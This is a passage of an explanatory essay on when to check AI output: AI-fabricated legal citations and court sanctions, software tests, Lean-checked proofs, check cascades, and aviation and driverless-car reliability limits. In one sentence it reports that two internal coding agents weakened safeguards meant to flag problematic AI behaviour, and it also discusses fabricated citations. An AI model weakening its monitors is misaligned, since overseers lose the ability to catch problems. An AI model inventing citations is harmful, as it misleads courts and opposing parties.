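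Some parties have agreed to disclose more. Twigger discusses *James v. Cerebro Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on separate validation rules for generative AI and required anyone using it to disclose the prompts. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* describes a protocol that measures recall, precision and a score combining the two.

Cameron doubts that recall and precision are enough. He watched a mock hearing at which the judge accepted AI review because of those statistics, and he objected to that reasoning. A model with 80% recall could still have missed, for example, every e-mail that used a code name for an illegal deal.

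### The duty to check every citation

Anyone who signs a filing in US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing's legal claims. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

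The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible about legal work in general. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, it lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the kind of work. The opinion gives no error rate at which a lawyer may stop checking. It requires lawyers to review the citations and correct any errors before submitting material to a court.

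The English High Court applied both standards in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The judges accepted AI as a useful tool for managing large disclosure exercises, the English equivalent of document review. They also held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, just as they do when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet search. In Ayinde's case, a barrister had cited a housing decision that didn't exist, with a reference number that belonged to a case about a charity's business rates.

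Newer rules are equally strict. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one state's amended court rules, which require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports similar proposals in California and Texas. Using a better product doesn't remove the duty either. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the appeals court replied that even tools from trusted legal companies can make errors.

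### Sanctions and the number of cases

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

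Most of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. When Vaquill AI analysed the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, though some of these sums were the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

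In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit appeals court imposed a typical fine in *Fletcher v. Experian*, ordering a lawyer to pay $2,500, and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June, the Ninth Circuit imposed a much heavier penalty in *Lnu v. Blanche*, fining two lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before it for six months. For most lawyers, losing six months of work in a court would cost far more than the fine. In November, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland attorney indefinitely over four invented cases and other violations (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)).

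A fake citation also harms people other than the one who files it. In a January ruling described in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins wrote that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. They can also harm the reputations of judges named as authors of invented opinions.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

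In 2024 a Stanford team led by Varun Magesh tested research tools from the two main legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The tools looked up legal documents before answering, and some marketing had promised that this would prevent hallucinations. According to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately, Westlaw's tool 41% and Ask Practical Law AI 19%. A third of the Westlaw tool's responses contained a hallucination. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more claims that could be false. These figures are now out of date because both publishers have since released new products (LLRX, 2026).

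Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a newer independent test, put 200 questions about US law to three legal AI products and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. When the products gave an answer, it was accurate 78% to 81% of the time. On a score that combined accuracy, source quality and presentation, the products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI got 69%. The lawyers' answers were shorter, and Vals AI thinks they may have lost marks for leaving out details that were in the reference answers.

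The test covered few of the tools that lawyers use most. LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew before publication. Companies that can withdraw after seeing the test are more likely to stay in if they expect to do well.

Models that answer from memory do much worse at finding legal authorities. In *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), 20 of 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time on tasks that required recalling specific cases. Testers also can't always tell whether a citation is fake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined 16,263 legal citations from language models, confirmed that 59% were real and could not determine whether another 9% were real or fake.

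None of these tests measures how often a citation from a current product is false, which is what a lawyer most needs to know. Demir's experiment suggests that the rate depends heavily on the question. Demir gave six language models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, the court had cited a case for. When none of the listed holdings was right, the models still picked one in 38% to 86% of questions, even though they could answer that none was right. A lawyer with a weak argument is likely to ask for a precedent that doesn't exist, so errors may be most common when the lawyer most wants the answer to be true.

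### Both standards in the break-even formula

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $5 a minute. Confirming that a case exists takes two minutes, and reading enough to confirm that it supports the argument takes another twelve. If a court notices half of all false citations and each one it notices costs the lawyer the median $3,000, the average loss per false citation is $1,500. For the discarded documents, suppose a reviewer paid $50 an hour reads 50 documents in that time and notices 60% of the responsive ones. Most missed documents are duplicates or trivial, so assume an average loss of $10 for each.

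| Check | Cost | Errors caught | Loss from an error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a discarded document | $1 | 60% | $10 | 17% |
| Confirm that a cited case exists | $10 | 100% | $1,500 | 0.67% |
| Confirm that it supports the argument | $60 | 90% | $1,500 | 4.4% |

At the example's 5.6% elusion rate, reading the discarded documents isn't worthwhile. It would cost $160,000 to find about 5,400 more responsive documents, or roughly $30 each. Both citation checks are worth their cost at any error rate close to those in the published tests. Checking a brief with 20 citations takes less than five hours and costs $1,400.

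Whether reading every document is worth the cost depends on rare, decisive ones. If one missed document in 1,000 were worth $50,000 to the other side, the average loss per missed document would be about $60, enough to justify reading the whole pile. An elusion test counts missed documents but doesn't measure their value, although lawyers can judge whether the ones in the sample matter.

Including other people's costs changes the result for citations. A New York judge ordered one attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). If half of all fake citations led to a loss of that size, the break-even rate for confirming that a case exists would be about one in 2,000.

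Demir also weighs wrong citations against unnecessary reviews. Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is, and so tries ratios of 1, 5 and 10. Under the table's assumptions, a wrong citation costs about 21 times as much as an unnecessary $70 check, so these ratios may be too low for court filings.

### Why the two standards differ

The cost of checking explains much of the difference. A brief has a few dozen citations, while a lawsuit can have hundreds of thousands of documents, nearly all of them unimportant. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because the courts require lawyers to check citations however accurate the tool is.

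Who bears the harm doesn't explain the difference, because it is a reason to be stricter about document review than about citations. When software misses a document, it usually hurts the opponent, who may never learn that the document existed. The side that ran the search may even benefit. A lawyer who files a fake citation risks a fine and a suspension, and so already has a reason to check. On this ground, courts should be stricter about document review than they are, or at least order parties to disclose their elusion rates.

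American lawyers sign both their court filings and their responses to document requests, so the signature doesn't fully explain why citations are checked more strictly. When lawyers hand over documents, they vouch for having made a reasonable search, which can still miss something. When they cite a case, they tell the judge that the decision exists and supports the argument, and the judge can rely on that only if someone has checked.

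The human error rate probably matters as much as the signature. People who read every document missed about 40% of the responsive ones, so courts had good reason to accept software that missed fewer. Lawyers hardly ever invented cases before they had chatbots, so a tool that fabricated one citation in 1,000 could still be worse than the process it replaced. In *Ayinde*, the High Court cited one case, unrelated to AI, in which a barrister had gone to prison for deliberately having a fake authority put before a court.

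Lawyers often cite real cases for points that the cases don't support, so the human baseline for this kind of error is much less impressive. The duty to check covers these errors too, but opponents and judges have to read the case to notice them.

### Whether to relax the citation rule

The case for relaxing the rule is that the tools are improving and clients pay for the hours lawyers spend checking. The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. A strict rule may also deprive people who can't afford a lawyer of some of the benefit of a tool that already answers legal questions about as well as lawyers do. Opinion 512 lets lawyers adjust their checking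 to the tool for work other than filings, and a court could allow the same for filings once a product had a proven record.

The fall in cases is weak evidence for such a change. Lawyers may be checking more because they have read about the sanctions. Courts often rule months after a filing, and the database may still be missing recent decisions. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Demir counts 933 matters in the database in which someone cited a real authority for something it didn't support. Demir also cites a study in which eight generations of ChatGPT models showed no consistent decline in false citations, though the newest, GPT-5.1, is now well out of date.

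Dropping the check would also move the work to other people. If judges could no longer assume that lawyers had looked up the cases they cite, the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff would each have to do the two-minute check, doubling the total work.

Better technology also makes checking faster, which lowers the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against those records. If such a tool cut the time needed to confirm a citation from two minutes to five seconds, the break-even rate would fall from 0.67% to 0.03%, or one in 3,600. An AI tool that just met the old threshold would have to cut its error rate by a factor of 24 to meet the new one.

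A program can therefore take over the search for invented cases, but the duty to check doesn't change. Confirming that a real case supports the argument is harder to automate. Demir tested models that choose between fixed options and assign a probability to each. When Demir accepted a language model's answer only if one of these models agreed with it, wrong citations fell by half. This check would be a useful first filter, but at the error rates in Demir's test, a lawyer would still need to read the cases.

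## Code and proofs checked by programs instead of people

Programs can take over much more of the checking in software and mathematics than in law, where a tool that looks up citations does only a small part of a lawyer's check. Developers run automatic tests on new code, and mathematicians use *proof checkers*, which confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need such checks more than chatbots do, because an error rate that is tolerable for a single answer can ruin a task with a hundred steps.

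### How errors accumulate over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps that must all be right, and each has an independent chance *p* of being wrong. As with the separate claims in a chatbot's answer, the chance that the whole task is right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

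An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most 100-step tasks. To succeed at 90% of them, it has to get 99.9% of its steps right.

These figures assume that the agent never corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that a check after each step notices a share *d* of errors, and the agent redoes a step until it passes. The chance that the step is still wrong when the agent moves on is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

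If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, a check that catches half of all errors raises its chance of success from 37% to about 60%. A check that catches 90% of errors raises it to about 90%, roughly the same as cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth.

How soon the agent learns of an error also matters. Suppose the only test comes at the end of the task and shows that something is wrong but not where, so the agent has to start over. With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step task takes 2.7 attempts on average. A 1,000-step task takes about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps. If the agent can test its work every 100 steps and return to the last point that passed, the same 1,000-step task takes only about 2,700 steps.

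Real errors are not independent. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) points out that an unnoticed mistake can spread when later reasoning relies on it. But errors can also cluster, as they do in chatbot answers, which leaves more tasks free of them. Some steps also don't have to be right. For example, an agent can repeat a search that finds nothing.

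Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, suggest that success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the simple formula predicts. The company estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate for October was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%.

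If agents made errors at a constant rate and never repaired them, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The October rate for the longer tasks would then be about 21% instead of 35%, and the March rate 5% instead of 13%. The agents may have been repairing some of their errors, or researchers may have given them long tasks only when they expected success. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned between March and October, so the rise in success rates doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

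Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that runs finished models. These rates are far too low to rely on unchecked work for anything important, but an agent can still save time if a person can spot its failures quickly. If a person needs 20 minutes to judge the result of a three-hour task and redoes the failures by hand, a 46% success rate cuts the average time from 180 minutes to 117, and even a 25% rate cuts it to 155.

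### What software tests miss

An automatic test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers can run thousands of tests on every change with little effort, but the tests find only the kinds of errors that someone thought to test for.

On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was, because some of it lacked enough tests and some was badly formatted or poorly written. Those agents are now well out of date, but code can still pass every test and be unacceptable to a project's *maintainers*, the people who have to keep it working. A team that also cares about how easy code is to maintain will underestimate *p* if it counts only failed tests as errors.

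The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to update and speed up old scientific programs. Much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results. One test is to run both versions on the same data and compare the numbers. This shows whether the agent preserved what the old program did, including any scientific mistakes, so a scientist still has to judge whether the method is right.

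If a team adds AI-written changes to its software without anyone reading them, the tests are the only check. Whether this is reasonable depends largely on how easily the team can undo a change. Suppose it costs $25 to read a change, and a reader catches 60% of the faults that the tests missed. If a fault in an internal report costs $200 to fix, reading saves money only when more than about 21% of changes contain such a fault. If a fault could destroy customers' records and cost $100,000 on average, the threshold falls to about 0.04%, or one change in 2,400. A sensible policy would therefore name the kinds of changes that may go in unread and set a separate error limit for each.

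The team could track how often it reverses changes it accepted without reading, but this would count only the faults that somebody noticed. Reading a random sample of those changes would give a better estimate of the error rate.

AI-written changes to tests or monitoring software are poor candidates for acceptance without human review, even if faults are rare, because a fault there can hide faults elsewhere. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

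### What the proof checker Lean guarantees

Unlike a software test, which covers only the inputs it tries, a mathematical proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check them. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's basic rules, unless the checker has a bug. The writer's error rate no longer matters, because Lean rejects a wrong step no matter who wrote it.

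Checking proofs by program prevents errors from accumulating, even in enormous proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes 13 million lines of code that Anthropic generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If every line had to be right, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of an unnoticed error, the whole proof would have only about one chance in 440,000 of being right. Lean can check every line, but doing so can require a powerful computer. The post's author ran out of memory trying to compile the code and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

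AI has made this kind of check much easier for ordinary papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results.

Proofs that no program has checked are less reliable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, then withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

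*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report from 金融界, reports that a single sign error broke an argument in one OpenAI manuscript and invalidated two others that depended on a related construction. Errors can therefore accumulate across papers as well as within them. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, mainly to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions.

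The three withdrawals are 0.4% of all the manuscripts and about 0.8% of those without Lean code. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate, because one day was far too short for mathematicians to read everything.

### Whether the formal statement matches the paper

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

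Lean will accept those two lines as a well-formed statement, but it will never accept a proof of them. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so Lean would accept a valid proof of the statement. That proof would not establish anything about Fermat's theorem.

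For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The Lean code for one claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who assumed that any paper with Lean code had a checked main result would have been wrong 13% of the time.

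Reading the statement costs much less than reading the proof. Suppose relying on a wrong result wastes $50,000 of later work. A referee who spends $4,000 worth of time on the whole paper and finds 70% of fatal errors is worth the cost if more than 11% of papers have one. If Lean has checked the proof, an expert might spend $100 comparing the statements and find 90% of mismatches. That check is worth the cost if the mismatch rate is above 0.22%, and the 13% above is about 60 times higher. A mismatch would usually waste less than $50,000, since a theorem that Lean hasn't checked may still be true, but the comparison would be worthwhile unless the loss were about 60 times smaller.

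Some statements take far longer than an hour to read. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. The Xena post reports that its author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. If each line independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that changed the meaning, the chance of at least one in 5,600 lines would be 43%.

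Xena calls the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a wrong definition would probably make such a theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

A checked theorem can also be narrower than the papers published with it. In December 2026, Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers released with the proof make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Those claims need a separate check before a reader relies on them.

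Lean experts worry about AI writing large libraries of definitions faster than people can read them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. Mathematicians build on one another's definitions, so an unnoticed mistake in one could change the meaning of thousands of later theorems without making Lean reject any of them.

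### How cheap checks change the break-even rate

A check that costs almost nothing is nearly always worth running, even if errors are very rare. If a test costs one cent and catches half of all errors, and each error costs $500, running the test saves money on average as long as more than one output in 25,000 has an error. It is harder to decide whether a person should also check the outputs that pass.

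Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and an automatic test catches 90 of those. Discarding those 90 leaves 10 wrong outputs among 910, an error rate of 1.1%. If each error costs $500, a human check that costs $5 per output and catches 80% of errors breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%. The human check was clearly worthwhile at the original 10% error rate, but after the automatic test it costs slightly more than it saves. If each error cost $50,000, the human check would still be well worth the money.

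Errors that pass an automatic test may also be the hardest for people to notice. That would further weaken the case for human checking, but it wouldn't make the outputs any more accurate.

### When the author and the checker make the same mistakes

Multiplying the miss rates of automatic checks works only if the checks miss faults independently. Two independent tests that each miss 28% of faults would both miss only about 8%. When an AI model writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading of the request may appear in each, so the tests may miss the same faults.

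Suppose a model writes 1,000 code changes and 100 are faulty, 80 because it made a slip and 20 because it misunderstood what the user wanted. Its tests catch 90% of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, because in those cases the tests check for the wrong behaviour.

1. The first set of tests catches 72 faults and leaves 28.
2. If a second set were independent, it would catch 72% of those, leaving about 8 faults and a residual error rate of 0.9%.
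3. If the same model writes the second set, it catches about 7 more slips but none of the misunderstandings. About 21 faults remain, a rate of 2.3%.

If reading a change costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $500, reading breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%. A team that assumed independence would estimate a rate of 0.9% and stop reading the changes, but the true rate is almost twice the break-even rate. More tests from the same model would hardly help, since the 20 misunderstandings would remain. A different checker that caught only half of each kind of fault would leave 14 faults, fewer than the model's own second set of tests would leave.

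Lean is a good check on AI-written proofs partly because it applies fixed rules, whereas a language model might accept a wrong argument that sounds persuasive. But Lean has had a bug that could have let through an invalid proof, and it may have others. A second proof checker written by different people would give some protection against such bugs. If the same AI writes both the paper and the formal statement, though, no proof checker can detect that the AI misunderstood the problem.

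### Language models that decide when to pay for a check

Developers can also use a cheap checker for most outputs and an expensive one for doubtful cases. The method that Hajihashemi and Shen propose works as follows:

1. The system picks one of several cheap checkers, favouring those that have done well for their price.
2. That checker scores an answer, and the system combines the score with how often the model's other attempts at the same question gave the same answer.
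3. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to the expensive checker.
4. It also sends the expensive checker a random sample of answers that it has already accepted or rejected, and uses the results to adjust the thresholds.

The researchers wanted the system to accept no more than 20% of wrong answers and reject no more than 20% of right ones. They tested it on mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia, with two small language models as the cheap checkers. Used individually, the small models accepted 26% to 84% of wrong answers, depending on the test. The combined system accepted 14% to 20%. It sent 15% to 25% of answers to the expensive checker, and in total cost 26% to 37% as much as sending every answer there.

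The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how common wrong answers are overall, as with negative results in eye screening. If the system just meets both limits, about 10% of accepted answers are wrong when 30 of every 100 answers overall are wrong, and 1.3% when five are.

On one of the mathematics tests, the system accepted 16.5% of wrong answers at 31% of the cost of sending every answer to the expensive checker. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, sending all 100 to that checker would add the price of 69 queries and prevent about five wrong acceptances. This would be worthwhile if the harm from each wrong acceptance exceeded the price of about 14 queries. The threshold would be somewhat lower if wrongly rejecting a good answer also did harm.

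In two of the four tests, however, the expensive checker was GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. Both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. Hajihashemi and Shen treated GPT-4o's judgment as the truth in those tests, so any mistake the models shared would have counted as a correct answer. The other two tests avoided this problem by using a program to compare answers with known solutions.

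Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a person as the last stage. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over when the small one's confidence is low, and a person handles cases that remain too uncertain. The system sets its thresholds to minimise

P(wrong answer released) + λ₁ × average computing cost + λ₂ × P(case goes to a person).

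The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are costs divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs $500 and a person's time costs $5 per case, λ₂ is 0.01. The method extends Chow's rule, which passes doubtful cases to people, by adding a stage between the first machine and the person.

These systems follow a fixed procedure for when to check, but an AI agent may have to decide for itself. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on 324 simulated tasks with imperfect partners and calculated the cheapest choice at every stage. In 74 of the tasks, the model had two partners, might later replace one of them, and could first pay to test either. A test was worth its price in 42 of those 74 tasks.

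Six of the seven models often bought needless tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 tasks where it should have skipped the test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Another test cost 0.30 units but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. The break-even formula assumes that someone acts on every error a check finds, and if no one does, the check has no value even when it detects every error.

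Claude Haiku 4.5 also skipped useful tests in 8 of the 42 tasks, and Qwen3.8 27B skipped them in 5. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 314 of the 324 tasks.

Telling the models the exact probabilities did not reliably help. When GPT-6 Luna was given them in a separate set of tasks, it corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Even when the models weren't told the probabilities, the task descriptions gave them the prices and the rules for working out the probabilities. An agent doing real work would often have to estimate both the prices and the probabilities. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment let many errors through when its instructions understated the error rate.

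## Aircraft and driverless cars: failure rates too low to test in advance

Aircraft flight control computers and driverless cars act too quickly for anyone to check each output first, the way a program can check a mathematical proof. A flight control computer responds to new readings at least ten times a second, and a driverless car that is about to brake cannot wait for a check. Someone therefore has to decide before service begins whether the system will fail rarely enough for the people on board to rely on it unchecked. In aviation, the required failure rate is too low for any test to measure.

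### The limits for aircraft systems

Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each class of failure, according to its severity. The limits below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of airliners. European regulators use the same classes.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
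| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Crew much less able to cope, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 at each step. By the break-even formula, that would make sense if each class did 100 times as much harm as the one before, but the limit for catastrophic failures has a different origin. In the 1960s, British regulators needed a standard for the supersonic airliner Concorde:

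1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10% of these, so all such failures together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures.
4. They divided the allowance equally, which left one in a billion hours for each.

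The figure is therefore based on the accident record of the time, a rough estimate and a round number. The FAA has kept it because airliners have been acceptably safe in service.

The limit applies to each possible failure, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A failure that exactly met the limit would have about a 6% chance of happening anywhere in that fleet. If the aircraft type had 100 such possible failures, we would expect six accidents. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen.

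Another rule forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, and provide backups, keep them separate and include warnings for the crew.

### Automatic landing in fog

Backups matter most when pilots have no time to step in. An airliner on final approach descends about 12 feet per second, so a pilot who first sees the runway through fog from 50 feet has about four seconds before touchdown. Aircraft that land in such fog carry several autopilot channels that monitor one another. If a channel fails above a set height, often 100 to 200 feet, the crew abandons the approach. If one fails below that height, the remaining channels finish the landing.

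Suppose an aircraft has three channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and it crashes if at least two of them fail in the last 30 seconds of a flight. The chance that a given channel fails in that time is about one in 1.2 million. If the channels fail independently, the chance that two do is about one in 480 billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three channels, such as a shared software fault, the chance of a crash is about one in 120 million. Averaged over a two-hour flight, that is about four times the limit per flight hour. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for anything that could make supposedly separate parts fail together, including errors in specification, design and maintenance.

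A landing can also go wrong when every part works, for example in a gust of wind. European rules allow, on average, no more than one automatic landing in a million to touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway. Manufacturers show that an aircraft meets this limit mainly by simulating huge numbers of landings in different winds, after using real landings to confirm that the simulator behaves like the aircraft.

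### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without that failure. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need a century to fly that many hours, and passengers would be relying on the unproven system the whole time.

Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

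They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In the six experimental programs they tried this on, finding the last bug alone before the program reached the target rate would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions failed independently, moderate testing of each would be enough. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable software, even a longer test wouldn't show whether failures are independent. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independence would predict a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10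 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures.

Aviation therefore relies on how engineers build software as well as on how it performs in tests. Engineers write down what the system must do, review the design against those requirements, and verify the finished program. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that engineers can prove a system correct only if they have designed it to be simple enough to prove. These methods find and prevent errors, but they don't measure how many remain. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified.

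### Why learned models are harder to approve

These substitutes for testing work poorly for a neural network. An engineer can specify how an autopilot should respond to a given height and speed, then check that the program does so. Developers train a neural network on examples because nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Reviewers therefore have no complete specification to compare the model with, and no line of code to identify as the mistake. Backups also help less, because two models trained on similar images may misread the same unusual scene. Simulation is harder too, because a simulated street has to include realistic people, while the physics of a landing aircraft is well understood.

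The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules to deal with this. In a 2026 account of its framework, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions its developer designed it for. Developers have to control how they collect, select and label data, test the system's robustness, and monitor its performance. They also have to link this evidence to the aviation safety assessment, so a learned component would presumably still face the usual failure limits. Good data and careful monitoring make failures less likely, but they can't show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours either.

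In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace, the specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA left generative AI for later and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal therefore doesn't provide a way to approve a language model that flies an airliner alone.

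### How many miles a driverless car would need

Driverless cars also depend on learned models, but the public case for them mostly compares them with human drivers. Even that much weaker standard is hard to test in advance. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles driven. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to do that. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, puts the requirement at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the developer wants to show, and concludes that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

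A researcher replying to them on a mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose a car causes either 0.1 deaths or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, an initial 10% suspicion that the car is the more dangerous kind should fall to 1.6%, and a 50% suspicion should fall to 13%. This reasoning makes the miles more useful, but the conclusion depends heavily on the initial judgement.

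### Waymo's crash record

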